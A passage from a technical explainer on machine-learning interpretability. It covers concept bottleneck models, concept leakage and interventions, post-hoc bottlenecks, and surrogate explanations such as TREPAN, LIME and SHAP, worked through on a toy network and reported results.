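| Independent | L_C(h(x), c) | L_Y(g(c), y) |
| Sequential | L_C(h(x), c) | L_Y(g(h(x)), y), after h is fixed |
| Joint | L_Y(g(h(x)), y) + λ·L_C(h(x), c) | the same sum, together with h |

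In the independent scheme, g learns from the true concept values, although it receives predicted ones in use. In the other two schemes, it learns from predicted values. Joint training also adjusts the concept values h produces to improve label prediction, and a smaller λ puts less weight on matching the true concepts. At λ = 0, nothing ties the values to the concepts, and the model is an ordinary network.

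Koh and colleagues tested the schemes on 36,369 knee X-rays and 11,788 photographs of birds. For the X-rays, the model predicted an arthritis grade from 0 to 3 through ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs. For the photographs, it classified birds into 200 species through 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

| Model | X-rays, typical error in the grade | Birds, wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
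| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, but it reduced accuracy on the birds by 2 to 7 percentage points. It also made the concepts easier to read from the model: the bottleneck models got about 3% of the bird attributes wrong, while linear probes on the ordinary network got 9% wrong. In another test, each bird species appeared against one type of background in training and a different type in testing. The ordinary network misclassified 63% of these birds, and the joint bottleneck model misclassified 48%.

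### Correcting a concept

A person who sees that the model has a concept wrong can overwrite its value and let g compute the label again. For example, we can attach a bottleneck with two concepts to the toy network's activations. It predicts "x1 is greater than 1" (c1 = 1) when a1 + a2 exceeds 2, and "x2 is positive" (c2 = 1) when a1 − a2 exceeds 0. The label is "yes" if both concepts are present, that is, if

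c1 + c2 − 1.5 > 0.

At the input (0, 3), the activations are (3, 0), so the model predicts both concepts. The total is 0.5 and the label is "yes". But x1 is 0, so the prediction of the first concept is wrong. Once a person sets c1 to 0, the total falls to −0.5 and the label changes to "no", which is correct.

Koh and colleagues simulated these human corrections by inserting the recorded concept values. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent models benefited most, as one would expect, because their g had learned from true values. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that their bird results are optimistic, because they assumed that experts never misidentify an attribute and that all birds of a species share the same attributes.

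Since g receives only the concept values, the label can depend on the input only through them. This seems to settle whether the model uses a concept, which a probe can't do, but one result casts doubt on it. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint model on the X-rays with λ = 0.01, replacing its predicted concept values with the true ones made its predicted grades slightly less accurate. Its g must have relied on something in the predicted values that the true values lacked.

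### How concept values leak information about the label

A bottleneck limits how many numbers reach g but not what those numbers encode. Suppose the toy bottleneck passes on a degree of confidence in "x1 is greater than 1" instead of a 0 or 1:

v = (a1 + a2) / (a1 + a2 + 2)

This exceeds 0.5 exactly when a1 + a2 exceeds 2, so the model predicts the concept for the same inputs as before. If the label is "x1 is at least 3", g can predict it perfectly by checking whether v is at least 0.75, as long as x1 ≥ |x2|.

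| Input | True concept | v | Label | Label after setting v to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1 | 0.67 | no (correct) | yes (wrong) |
| (3, 0) | 1 | 0.75 | yes (correct) | yes (correct) |

The true concept is the same for both inputs, but the confidence differs because it also encodes how large x1 is. Researchers call this leakage, meaning that the predicted value carries information about the label beyond the concept's meaning. When a person replaces 0.67 with the true value, that information is lost and a correct label becomes wrong.

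Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage occurs even if h never sees the labels. Their task was to tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using the concepts "is a four" and "is a five". They removed all fours and fives from the data, so both concepts were always absent and should have been useless. They trained h on the concepts first, fixed it, and then trained g on its probabilities. With equal numbers of odd and even digits, guessing would be right 50% of the time, but g was right 69%. They explain that the probability of "four" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and other digits, so it also reflects other aspects of the digit's shape.

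Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage by comparing predicted and true concept values. For concept i, with predicted value ĉi and true value ci, their score is

max(0, (I(ĉi, y) − I(ci, y)) / H(y)).

H(y) is the uncertainty about the label, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing a value reduces that uncertainty. If (2, 1) and (3, 0) are the only inputs and are equally common, v determines the label but the true concept gives no information about it, so the score is 1, the maximum. A second score measures how much more information the predicted concepts give about each other than the true concepts do.

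Leakage can be undetectable from accuracy alone. Parisini and colleagues compared two models that predicted the concepts in an artificial tabular dataset with over 99% accuracy and the labels with about 99%. One passed probabilities to the label predictor g, and the other passed unbounded scores. When every predicted concept was replaced with its true value, the first model was as accurate as a label predictor trained on true concepts, while the second was 30 percentage points worse. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the leakage score and this kind of accuracy loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

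One way to reduce leakage is to train g on true concept values and pass it only zeros and ones. Parisini and colleagues found leakage scores close to zero for such models. However, *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that these models start out far less accurate than the paper's own softer variants and improve slowly when people correct only a few concepts. Using only zeros and ones also doesn't guarantee that the concepts are meaningful. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount about the data.

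### Missing concepts

Leakage is strongest when the concept list omits something the label depends on. Many designs therefore give the extra information a route of its own. A hybrid bottleneck adds unlabelled activations next to the concept values. A concept embedding model represents each concept by a vector instead of a number. For every input, it computes a vector p for "present", a vector n for "absent" and a probability v, and passes on

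v·p + (1 − v)·n.

A person corrects the concept by setting v to 1 or 0, which selects p or n. But the model computes p and n separately for each input, so the "striped" vector for a tiger can differ from the one for a zebra even after the correction. Models with concept embeddings often match the accuracy of ordinary networks, but they still need concept annotations, and their vectors can carry much more than the concept's meaning.

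A low leakage score doesn't show that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a single run in which concept embeddings scored 0.098 and a plain bottleneck scored 0.052. Another design scored only 0.002, because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga trained models to recognise birds from only 22 attributes. A hybrid bottleneck with 500 additional unlabelled activations reached 73.3% accuracy, against 47.6% for an independent bottleneck, and the two predicted the attributes almost equally well. To teach g to respond to corrections, the hybrid's training included an extra term for the label error after all concepts have been corrected.

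He also compared the two models' five most heavily weighted activations for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, about as many as between two independent bottlenecks trained from different random starts. This suggests that the hybrid uses the named concepts in much the same way. The list of concepts still isn't a full explanation, because much of the gain in accuracy must come from information outside it. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this but considers a partial explanation of an accurate model more useful than an equally partial one of an inaccurate model.

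In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) reply that people rarely correct every concept. They define the harm of correcting a set of concepts as the resulting increase in average label error. Espinosa Zarlenga had proposed two conditions for harmless leakage: the extra activations must hold all the label information the concepts lack, and each concept's own information must stay in its own value. Verghese and colleagues prove that corrections can do any amount of harm even if the second condition holds exactly and the first is arbitrarily close to holding.

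Partial corrections can make a prediction worse even without leakage. Suppose the label is "yes" if at least one of two concepts is present. For some input the true values are (0, 1), but the model predicts (1, 0). The two mistakes cancel, so the label is correct. If a person corrects only the first concept, the values become (0, 0) and the label changes to "no". Correcting the second concept as well changes it back to "yes". Espinosa Zarlenga's extra training term covers only the case where every concept has been corrected. Verghese and colleagues found that it didn't reliably prevent harm from partial corrections, so they added a penalty for each correction that increases the error. Together, the two terms made harm from partial corrections much rarer and smaller without reducing accuracy.

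### Hidden concepts that contradict known ones

A missing concept can also distort how the known ones relate to each other. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with someone who believes the Earth is flat and describes places by their distance from each pole. This person expects moving towards one pole to mean moving away from the other. But a traveller who descends below the surface gets closer to both, which the person can't make sense of without the concept of depth.

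To look for such cases in a network, Parisini and colleagues train a concept bottleneck and a sparse autoencoder on the same activations. They then compare the directions of two known concepts with each direction from the autoencoder. Let Z be the similarity between the two known directions, and S1 and S2 their similarities to the learned direction. The three are frustrated if

sign(Z) ≠ sign(S1·S2).

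For example, suppose the known directions are 100 degrees apart and the learned direction is halfway between them. The cosine similarity between the known directions, Z, is −0.17, while their similarities to the learned direction, S1 and S2, are both 0.64. The known concepts are therefore negatively similar to each other, but both are positively similar to the learned one. The strength of the frustration is |S1·S2|, or about 0.41. The frustration score for each pair of known concepts is the highest such value among all learned directions.

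Ordinary angles did not reliably reveal frustration in the paper's tests, so the score uses a similarity that gives more weight to directions that strongly affect a separate black-box classifier's predictions near its decision boundary. This classifier must be sensitive to different directions for different inputs. If it were sensitive to the same single direction for every input, all similarities would be 1 or −1 and frustration could never occur.

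In 600 simulated datasets, bottleneck models were less accurate when hidden concepts contradicted the correlations among known concepts than when they reinforced those correlations (p < 0.0001). The black-box classifier's accuracy did not clearly differ between the two cases (p = 0.13), so the contradiction had not simply made the task harder.

Parisini and colleagues then studied photographs of gulls and terns, and sarcasm in 28,000 headlines. For the headlines, the known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, and the hidden one was the sentiment's intensity. In both tasks, the frustration score for the two known concepts fell when a new bottleneck included the hidden one. This is weak evidence, because the p-value was 0.0488 each time and came from ten rounds of cross-validation with overlapping training data. The researchers also chose concepts whose correlations already had the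 right pattern. No one has yet shown that the score can help someone find a concept they didn't know was missing.

### Adding a bottleneck to a finished model

Annotating thousands of images with dozens of concepts takes a lot of work, so several methods reuse a trained network instead. A post-hoc concept bottleneck, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds a concept activation vector for each concept and projects the network's activations onto it. A new linear classifier then predicts the label from the projections. This requires some example images for each concept but no concept annotations for the rest of the training data. If the network is CLIP, which represents images and text in the same space, the concept's name can replace the example images.

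Other methods have a language model write the list of concepts, for instance by asking it how to recognise each bird species. This saves most of the human work but weakens the link between a concept's name and its value. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that such lists include properties that no picture can show, such as "spicy", "loud" or, for skin lesions, "warm to the touch". Some designs also add an uninterpretable component to make up for lost accuracy.

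De Santis and colleagues cite a more worrying result by Yan and colleagues, who replaced the concepts with random words and got similar accuracy. This is possible because a linear classifier can reconstruct the original activations from enough projections, whatever the projections are called. In the toy network, we could name the direction (1, 2) "spicy" and the direction (2, 1) "loud". The projections are a1 + 2·a2 and 2·a1 + a2, and a third of their sum is a1 + a2, the network's exact output. At (2, 1) they are 5 and 7, and a third of 12 is 4. The explanation "5/3 from spicy and 7/3 from loud" adds up to the exact output, but it is meaningless because we chose the names arbitrarily.

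### Concepts taken from the model itself

De Santis and colleagues derive concepts from a network's activations instead of guessing which ones it might have learned. Their method, M-CBM, trains a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a finished image classifier and discards features that are rarely active. For each remaining feature, the researchers show GPT-4.1 ten images that activate it and ten that don't, and GPT-4.1 suggests a name. GPT-4.1 then marks whether the named concept is present in up to 1,000 selected images. The researchers train a new concept layer on these marks and a linear classifier on top, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. They don't use the autoencoder's features directly as the bottleneck because a name is only a hypothesis about what a feature responds to.

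The table gives accuracies for models whose explanations have the same average length, five concepts. Length here is the number of concepts needed to cover 95% of the total contribution to a class score, ignoring signs.

| Model | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| LF-CBM (concepts from a language model) | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| VLG-CBM variant (the same, marked by an object detector) | 69.1% | 64.6% | too costly |
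| M-CBM | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |

Naming and marking the concepts cost about 16 cents each, roughly $45 for the 278 bird concepts and $425 for the 2,648 ImageNet concepts. The concept layer's predictions agreed well with GPT-4.1's marks on new bird images. But no human annotations exist for these concepts, so this agreement shows that the layer learned what GPT-4.1 marked, not that the marks were right.

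To test for leakage, the researchers repeated the bird experiment with random words in place of the concepts. The original VLG-CBM matched the accuracy of the unmodified network with only one or two random words per prediction. It looks for a concept only in images of the classes the concept was written for, so learning the concept is almost the same as learning the class. The variant in the table removes this shortcut. M-CBM did better with its real concepts than with random words when explanations used three to five concepts, but the advantage mostly disappeared at ten or more. Some leakage remained even with short explanations, since the models trained on random words were still much more accurate than chance.

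### Replacement or surrogate

A bottleneck fitted afterwards explains different things depending on which model makes the decisions. If a hospital replaces its classifier with the M-CBM, the concept values and weights are used to calculate each new diagnosis, so they explain how the diagnosis follows from those values, but not how the network arrived at them. If the hospital keeps the original classifier and consults the M-CBM only for explanations, the M-CBM is a surrogate. Setting one of its concepts to zero then shows how the surrogate would respond, not how the classifier would. Kůr and colleagues make the same distinction for discovered concepts, whose contributions describe the prediction made from the rebuilt activations, not the original prediction.

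A surrogate needs a fidelity score even when its accuracy is similar to the original model's. De Santis and colleagues trained M-CBM's final classifier on the correct labels, not on the original network's predictions. The two models' accuracies on the bird images are 73.7% and 76.7%, so they must disagree on at least 3% of the images and could disagree on nearly half. The true figure is probably much closer to 3%, because both models use the same underlying activations.

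Even with high fidelity, the two models might work in different ways. In the earlier completeness example, the toy network's data contain only inputs with x1 = x2, so a bottleneck with "the size of x2" as its single concept would match the network perfectly on those data. But at (2, 1), the bottleneck would predict 2, while the network outputs 4.

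## What can a simple model fitted to inputs and outputs explain?

Many surrogate models can be fitted using only a network's inputs and outputs, whereas a bottleneck added to a finished network needs the network's activations. These surrogates therefore work even for a credit-scoring system that a bank has bought but can't inspect internally. Unlike replacement models, which copy a network's internal parts, they can explain only how the output varies with the input, and only over the inputs the researcher tried.

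### Trees that imitate a whole model

A small decision tree is a convenient global surrogate because a reader can follow its yes-or-no questions from the top to an answer. Craven and Shavlik presented TREPAN, a method for growing such a tree, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995).

Ordinary tree-growing programs learn from a fixed dataset. Each question splits the data, so a program has to choose the lower questions from only a few examples. TREPAN avoids this by generating new inputs and running the network to obtain their classes. For each input, it draws every feature's value from that feature's distribution in the training data, while keeping to the answers that lead to the current node of the tree. In Craven and Shavlik's tests, it considered at least 1,000 inputs before choosing each question. It always expands the node with the highest value of

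(share of inputs that reach the node) × (1 − fidelity at the node),

where fidelity is the share of those inputs on which the tree and the network agree. New questions therefore go where they could remove the most disagreement. A question can also take the form "do at least two of these three conditions hold?", which would otherwise require several splits. Growth stops when nearly all inputs at each node belong to one class or when the tree reaches a size limit, which was 15 questions in the tests.

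Craven and Shavlik compared these trees with trees that a standard program, C4.5, had learned directly from the data.

| Dataset | Network accuracy | C4.5 tree accuracy | TREPAN tree accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

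The TREPAN trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on all four datasets, although the difference on the promoter dataset was not statistically significant. Their fidelity is harder to judge. A DNA sequence either is or isn't a promoter, so whenever the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is right. They disagree on 14.3% of the sequences, and the network is 3 percentage points more accurate, so only the network is right on 8.65% and only the tree on 5.65%. On that 5.65%, the tree classifies the sequences correctly but explains the network badly, because it hides the network's mistakes.

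The toy network shows how fidelity depends on the way TREPAN generates its inputs. Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 3, and we want to predict whether the output is at least 3. Asking only whether x1 is at least 1.5 gives the right answer for 87.5% of this square. All the errors lie in the triangle where x1 is below 1.5 but x1 + x2 is at least 3. If x1 is never smaller than x2 in real data, no real input falls into the triangle and the one-question tree is perfect. But TREPAN draws x1 and x2 separately, so it would still generate inputs there and add questions for cases that never occur.

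### LIME, step by step

A decision tree small enough to read usually has to simplify a large model greatly. LIME explains one prediction at a time, so its surrogate only has to fit the model's behavior near that input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents LIME as a method for any classifier.

LIME first describes the input with features that can be on or off. For a text, each feature is a word, and switching it off means deleting it. For a photograph, each feature is a patch of similar pixels, and switching it off means turning the patch grey. These features needn't be the variables the model receives, since a language model works with vectors, not whole words. LIME then runs the model on variants of the input, each made by switching off a random selection of features.

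Variants closer to the original count for more. If x is the original input and z a variant, the weight is

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²),

where D is a distance and σ is the kernel width, which determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. LIME then looks for the linear model g that minimises

sum over the variants of π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²,

where z′ lists which features are on in z. It also limits g to at most K features, for example ten words, so that people can read it. Trying every combination of K features would take too long. LIME therefore selects them with the Lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then calculates their coefficients by weighted least squares. With 5,000 variants, explaining one prediction of a forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a 2016 laptop. For a large image classifier, it took about ten minutes.

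Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. For one post, the most influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message header and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism". A word's influence is easy to confirm by deleting the word and running the classifier again, so this finding doesn't require much trust in the surrogate.

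They also tested LIME on classifiers that used no more than ten words for any prediction, so they knew which words LIME should find. It found over 90% of them on average. This shows that LIME can find the right features, but they didn't test whether its coefficients were right.

### The toy network at (2, 1)

To apply these steps to the toy network, we can treat x1 and x2 as the on/off features and let "off" mean 0. Two features allow four variants, so there is no need to sample. If all four have the same weight, the best linear fit is

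g = 0.25 + 3.5·z1 + 0.5·z2,

where z1 and z2 are 1 for "on" and 0 for "off".

| Features on | Input | Network output | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | (2, 1) | 4 | 4.25 |
| x1 only | (2, 0) | 4 | 3.75 |
| x2 only | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.75 |
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.25 |

The simple model's coefficients differ from the original model's slopes at (2, 1), even though the fit seems excellent, with an R² of about 0.98. The slopes are 2 for x1 and 0 for x2, while the coefficients are 3.5 and 0.5. The difference for x1 is partly due to units, because 3.5 is the effect of raising x1 by 2, or 1.75 per unit. Units can't explain the difference for x2, because its slope is 0 in any units.

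The fit gives x2 a coefficient of 0.5 because it averages over situations in which x1 is on and off. Switching on x2 leaves the output at 4 when x1 is on and raises it from 0 to 1 when x1 is off, so the average increase is 0.5. The coefficients and the slopes are both correct, but the coefficients describe how the two values together account for an output of 4 when the alternative is (0, 0), while the slopes describe what would happen if one value changed a little. A person who wants to change the output by making small adjustments needs the slopes, and the high R² does not reveal that the coefficients measure something else.

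### Weights that yield Shapley values

Game theorists developed Shapley values to divide a team's winnings among its members. When applied to a model, the method switches on the features one after another and records how much each one changes the output. Because the change may depend on which features are already on, the method averages each feature's changes over all possible orders. If x1 comes first in the toy network, it adds 4 and x2 adds 0. If x2 comes first, it adds 1 and x1 adds 3. The Shapley values are therefore 3.5 for x1 and 0.5 for x2, which sum to the difference between the output of 4 and the starting value of 0.

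Explanations that give every feature a share of the output have a common form, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used results from game theory to show that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions on it:

- The shares and the starting value add up exactly to the model's output.
- A feature that is missing from the input gets nothing.
- If a model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same whichever other features are on, its share doesn't fall.

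Their general method, Kernel SHAP, computes these values with the same kind of regression as LIME. It drops the limit on the number of features and replaces the proximity weights. For M features, of which s are on, a variant's weight is

(M − 1) / (C(M, s) · s · (M − s)),

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of M. If all or none of the features are on, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, which forces the fit to match the output exactly for those two variants. Software can use a very large number instead, such as the million mentioned in *shapr* (2025), which describes a tool for computing Shapley values and traces the regression back to work by Charnes and colleagues in 1988.

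With ten features, the Shapley weight is 0.1 for a variant with one or nine features on, but only about 0.0014 for one with five on. LIME's proximity weights are usually largest for variants with most features on, whereas Shapley weights are also large for those with most features off. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that the choice of weights strongly affects how the regression divides non-linear effects among features.

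In the toy network, even equal weights gave the Shapley values as coefficients, because there are only two features. Suppose instead that an output is 1 if three features are all on, and 0 otherwise. By symmetry, the Shapley values are 1/3 each. A fit with equal weights gives each feature 1/4 and has an intercept of −1/4, so it predicts 0.5 for the original input instead of 1. According to *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020), other weights also give coefficients known from game theory. Shapley values follow from the three conditions, but a user still has to decide whether those conditions suit the question.

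### What "off" means

Most models can't run with a missing input, so every explainer of this kind has to substitute some value for it. In the toy network, we replaced missing values with 0. If we use (1, 0) as the reference instead, the output is 2 with both features off, 4 with only x1 on, 2 with only x2 on and 4 with both on. The Shapley values become 2 for x1 and 0 for x2, even though the network and the input are unchanged. The credit for x2 disappears because all four variants now lie in the region where the network equals 2·x1.

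Patient data rarely has a natural zero, as nobody has a blood pressure of 0. To remove a feature, explainers therefore often replace its value with values from other people in the data and average the model's outputs. But if features are correlated, this can create combinations that never occur, such as a height of 190 centimetres with a weight of 40 kilograms. The model's output for such a person may be arbitrary, because its training data included no similar cases. The alternative is to use only replacement values that are likely given the features that were kept.

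The two approaches can give different results even on a simple model. Suppose the toy network's data contain only (2, 1) and (4, 2), equally often, and we want to explain the output of 8 at (4, 2). The average output is 6, so we have a difference of 2 to divide between the two inputs.

| How to fill in a missing value | Share of x1 | Share of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| From either data point at random | 2 | 0 |
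| Only with values that fit the known one | 1 | 1 |

The first row uses inputs such as (2, 2), which are not in the data, and correctly gives x2 no credit. The second row uses only real inputs. In these data, x1 can be worked out from x2, so either feature is enough to predict the output, and they share the credit equally. An explainer that uses only real inputs can therefore give credit to a feature the model doesn't use.

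*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) notes that the two approaches agree only if the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by the second approach, but simplify the calculation by assuming independence, which turns it into the first. Users who see only a chart of SHAP values may not know which approach it reflects. Sarpong and Commey therefore want researchers to report the reference values along with the results. They also list deliberate manipulation among the common failures of such explanations, since a developer can make a harmful model produce explanations that look harmless.

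The choice of on/off features can also rule out an explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". A list of patches can't explain that label, because the tone is a property of the whole photograph.

### How large should the neighbourhood be?

The kernel width σ is supposed to determine how local LIME's explanation is. For the toy network, let the squared distance D² be the number of features that are off. The table shows the coefficients for several widths.

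| Kernel width σ | Coefficient of x1 | Coefficient of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 3.27 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 3.44 | 0.44 |
| Very large | 3.50 | 0.50 |

As the kernel narrows, the credit for x2 disappears and the coefficient of x1 approaches 3, the drop in output from switching off x1 alone. It doesn't approach 4, which is x1's slope of 2 multiplied by its value of 2. The kernel width only changes how much weight each variant gets, and the only variants are the four inputs made by keeping each feature or setting it to 0, none of which lies just beside (2, 1). Estimating the slopes would require sampling small changes in x1 and x2.

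If the model is itself linear, with f = b + w1·x1 + w2·x2, and "off" means 0, the output for every variant is exactly b + w1·x1·z1 + w2·x2·z2. A linear fit with enough variants therefore recovers w1·x1 and w2·x2, however the variants are weighted. LIME's version for tabular data divides each column into ranges, which complicates the mathematics. Damien Garreau and Ulrike von Luxburg analysed a form of it in 2020 and derived formulas for its coefficients when the model is linear. They found that the coefficients are proportional to the model's gradient, so LIME does detect meaningful features. But they also showed that a poor choice of settings can make LIME miss important features, even for such a simple model.

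Real models are rarely linear over LIME's default neighbourhood. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) report in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* that the default kernel width for tables is 0.75·√n, where n is the number of columns, which they don't consider truly local. For a neural network trained on 13 measurements of each wine, the typical error of LIME's surrogate was 0.06 with a width of 0.1 and 0.50 with the default. The surrogate was predicting probabilities, which range from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.50 makes it almost useless.

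The neighbourhood should match the change the user has in mind, so a very narrow one isn't always better. An applicant who wants to know whether earning an extra 10,000 a year would get a loan approved can't find out from a surrogate that is accurate only for changes of 100. No automatic procedure can determine what change a user is interested in.

### Surrogates that can bend

In a neighbourhood wide enough to be useful, the model may not behave like a straight line. In the toy network with x1 fixed at 2, the output for any x2 from 0 upwards is

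4 + max(0, x2 − 2).

It stays at 4 until x2 reaches 2 and then rises, so no single slope fits both parts.

Shrestha and colleagues replace LIME's linear model with a sum of terms like max(0, x2 − 2). They also sample variants inside a ball around the input, instead of sampling widely and giving distant variants less weight. On five tabular datasets, their method's average error was 65% lower than LIME's. Most of this reduction may be due to the sampling. An earlier method, LEMON, samples in the same way but keeps the linear model, and its error was already 47% lower than LIME's. Replacing LEMON's linear model with the new terms reduced the error by a further 32%. LEMON did better in a few settings, such as a neural network on breast cancer data with the default kernel width.

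*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* instead uses a small tree with gradual thresholds to explain a neural network with four hidden layers. Fidelity here is the R² between the surrogate's and the network's outputs near each input. Stability is the average cosine similarity between explanations from repeated runs. The table shows results for four of the eight datasets.

| Dataset | Fidelity, linear | Fidelity, neural tree | Stability, linear | Stability, neural tree |
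|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 0.297 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.243 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.816 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.920 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Ames housing | 0.865 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

The neural tree had higher fidelity than the linear surrogate on seven of the eight datasets, all but Ames housing. Linear surrogates, though widely used, accounted for less than 40% of the variation in the network's outputs on four datasets, so a chart of their coefficients would describe only a minor part of the network's behaviour near the input. But the neural tree was less stable on all eight datasets, and a more flexible surrogate is also harder to read. The experiments didn't test whether people could understand either kind of explanation.

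### Why explanations change between runs

LIME chooses its variants at random, so two runs on the same prediction can give different explanations. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* describes this as a known weakness, yet reports stability scores of 0.98 or more for its linear surrogates. Explanations can differ despite such high scores because the scores are cosine similarities, which depend mostly on the largest coefficients. If one run gives three features the coefficients 10, 1 and 0, and another gives them 10, 0 and 1, the similarity is 0.99, although the second most important feature has changed. This might not matter to a user who cares only about the main reason for a prediction, but it could mislead someone reading a list of the top five reasons.

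More variants reduce this kind of noise, but they don't help if the model itself changes when engineers retrain it. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), retraining with a different random seed changed which feature had the highest SHAP importance in 68% of 77 public datasets. The paper attributes this to correlated features rather than to SHAP, which computes the right values for each model. If x1 and x2 were equal throughout the training data, the formulas 2·x1, 2·x2 and x1 + x2 would fit equally well, and training might produce any of them. An accurate explanation would then name x1, x2 or both, depending on which formula training produced. None of these models alone would show that x1 matters more than x2 in the world.

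### What attributions can't tell us about nearby inputs

People often use attributions, the shares of a model's output that a method such as SHAP assigns to each feature, to predict what would happen if an input changed. In one study of clinical trials, researchers took near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the overall result. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such inferences can fail completely.

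The theorem covers methods with two properties. First, the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output for the reference inputs. Second, if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have these properties. Integrated Gradients adds up a model's slopes along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

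A model with a single input is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose the reference is 0, the actual input is 1, and we compare two models:

A(x) = x

B(x) = min(3x, 2 − x)

A and B both output 0 at the reference and 1 at the actual input, so x gets an attribution of 1 in both cases. But if x rises slightly above 1, A's output rises and B's falls. The attribution doesn't show this difference because it depends on the outputs at the two end points, not on the slope at the actual input.

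Bilodeau and colleagues extended this to models with many inputs. For any attribution and any behaviour near the input, there is a model that has both, provided the class of models is flexible enough to bend between the input and the reference inputs. Neural networks with ReLUs are. Suppose a user tries to tell from the attribution whether raising a feature raises the output. The theorem implies that

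(worst-case accuracy for models where it does) + (worst-case accuracy for models where it doesn't) ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin would achieve the same total. An attribution of zero also doesn't guarantee that the model ignores the feature.

The methods might work better on trained networks than in the worst case, so the researchers also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and varied individual features by up to 10% of their range to measure how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost all tests. On tabular data, the plain gradient and a version of LIME that adds small random changes to the input sometimes did much better. On images, all the methods were about as good as guessing.

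These results mean that a rejected applicant shouldn't use SHAP values alone to decide what to change. The values aren't wrong, but they measure something other than the effect of such a change. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest testing that effect directly by running the model on many nearby inputs. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect whether small changes in ten pixels affect a suitably smooth model's output, with over 90% probability and no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features varied together, so this method works best for narrow questions.

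### High fidelity can miss what makes a model accurate

Some users want to know why a model predicts better than a simpler one. A surrogate with high fidelity may not help them, as Eshbaugh found with a neural network that predicts medical insurance costs. A linear surrogate reproduced the network's outputs with an R² of 0.92. The next table shows how well each model predicted the actual costs.

| Model | R² with actual costs |
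|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on the costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate trained on the network's outputs | 0.67 |

The surrogate did worse than the other linear model, as expected, because no linear model can fit the training data better than one fitted to them directly. The network's advantage over both matters more, because it could come only from something nonlinear, which the surrogate leaves out. Someone who studied the surrogate would learn most of what the network does but nothing about why it outperforms linear regression.

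The size of the surrogate's deficit is strange, however. If both linear models were exact least-squares fits and all the scores came from the same data, a linear correction could raise the network's R² to about 0.98. Training would normally have already made such an easy improvement. The exact figures may therefore partly result from how Eshbaugh fitted or tested the models, though this doesn't affect the argument.

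In a further test on California house prices, Eshbaugh trained the models on districts with incomes in the middle 80% and then applied them to the richest 10% as well. Fidelity was about 0.65 in both groups, but the more accurate model differed. The surrogate's typical error was 0.199 higher than the network's in the middle group and 0.086 lower among the richest.

Unlike Eshbaugh's surrogates, the trees from TREPAN predicted better than trees trained directly on the data. This is probably because a tree-growing program runs short of examples, and a network can label as many more as it needs. Linear regression has few coefficients to estimate, so it gains little from extra labels and inherits the network's errors. Whether a surrogate predicts better than a simple model trained directly on the data therefore depends on the kind of surrogate, and can't be determined from fidelity alone.

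### Rudin's case for interpretable models

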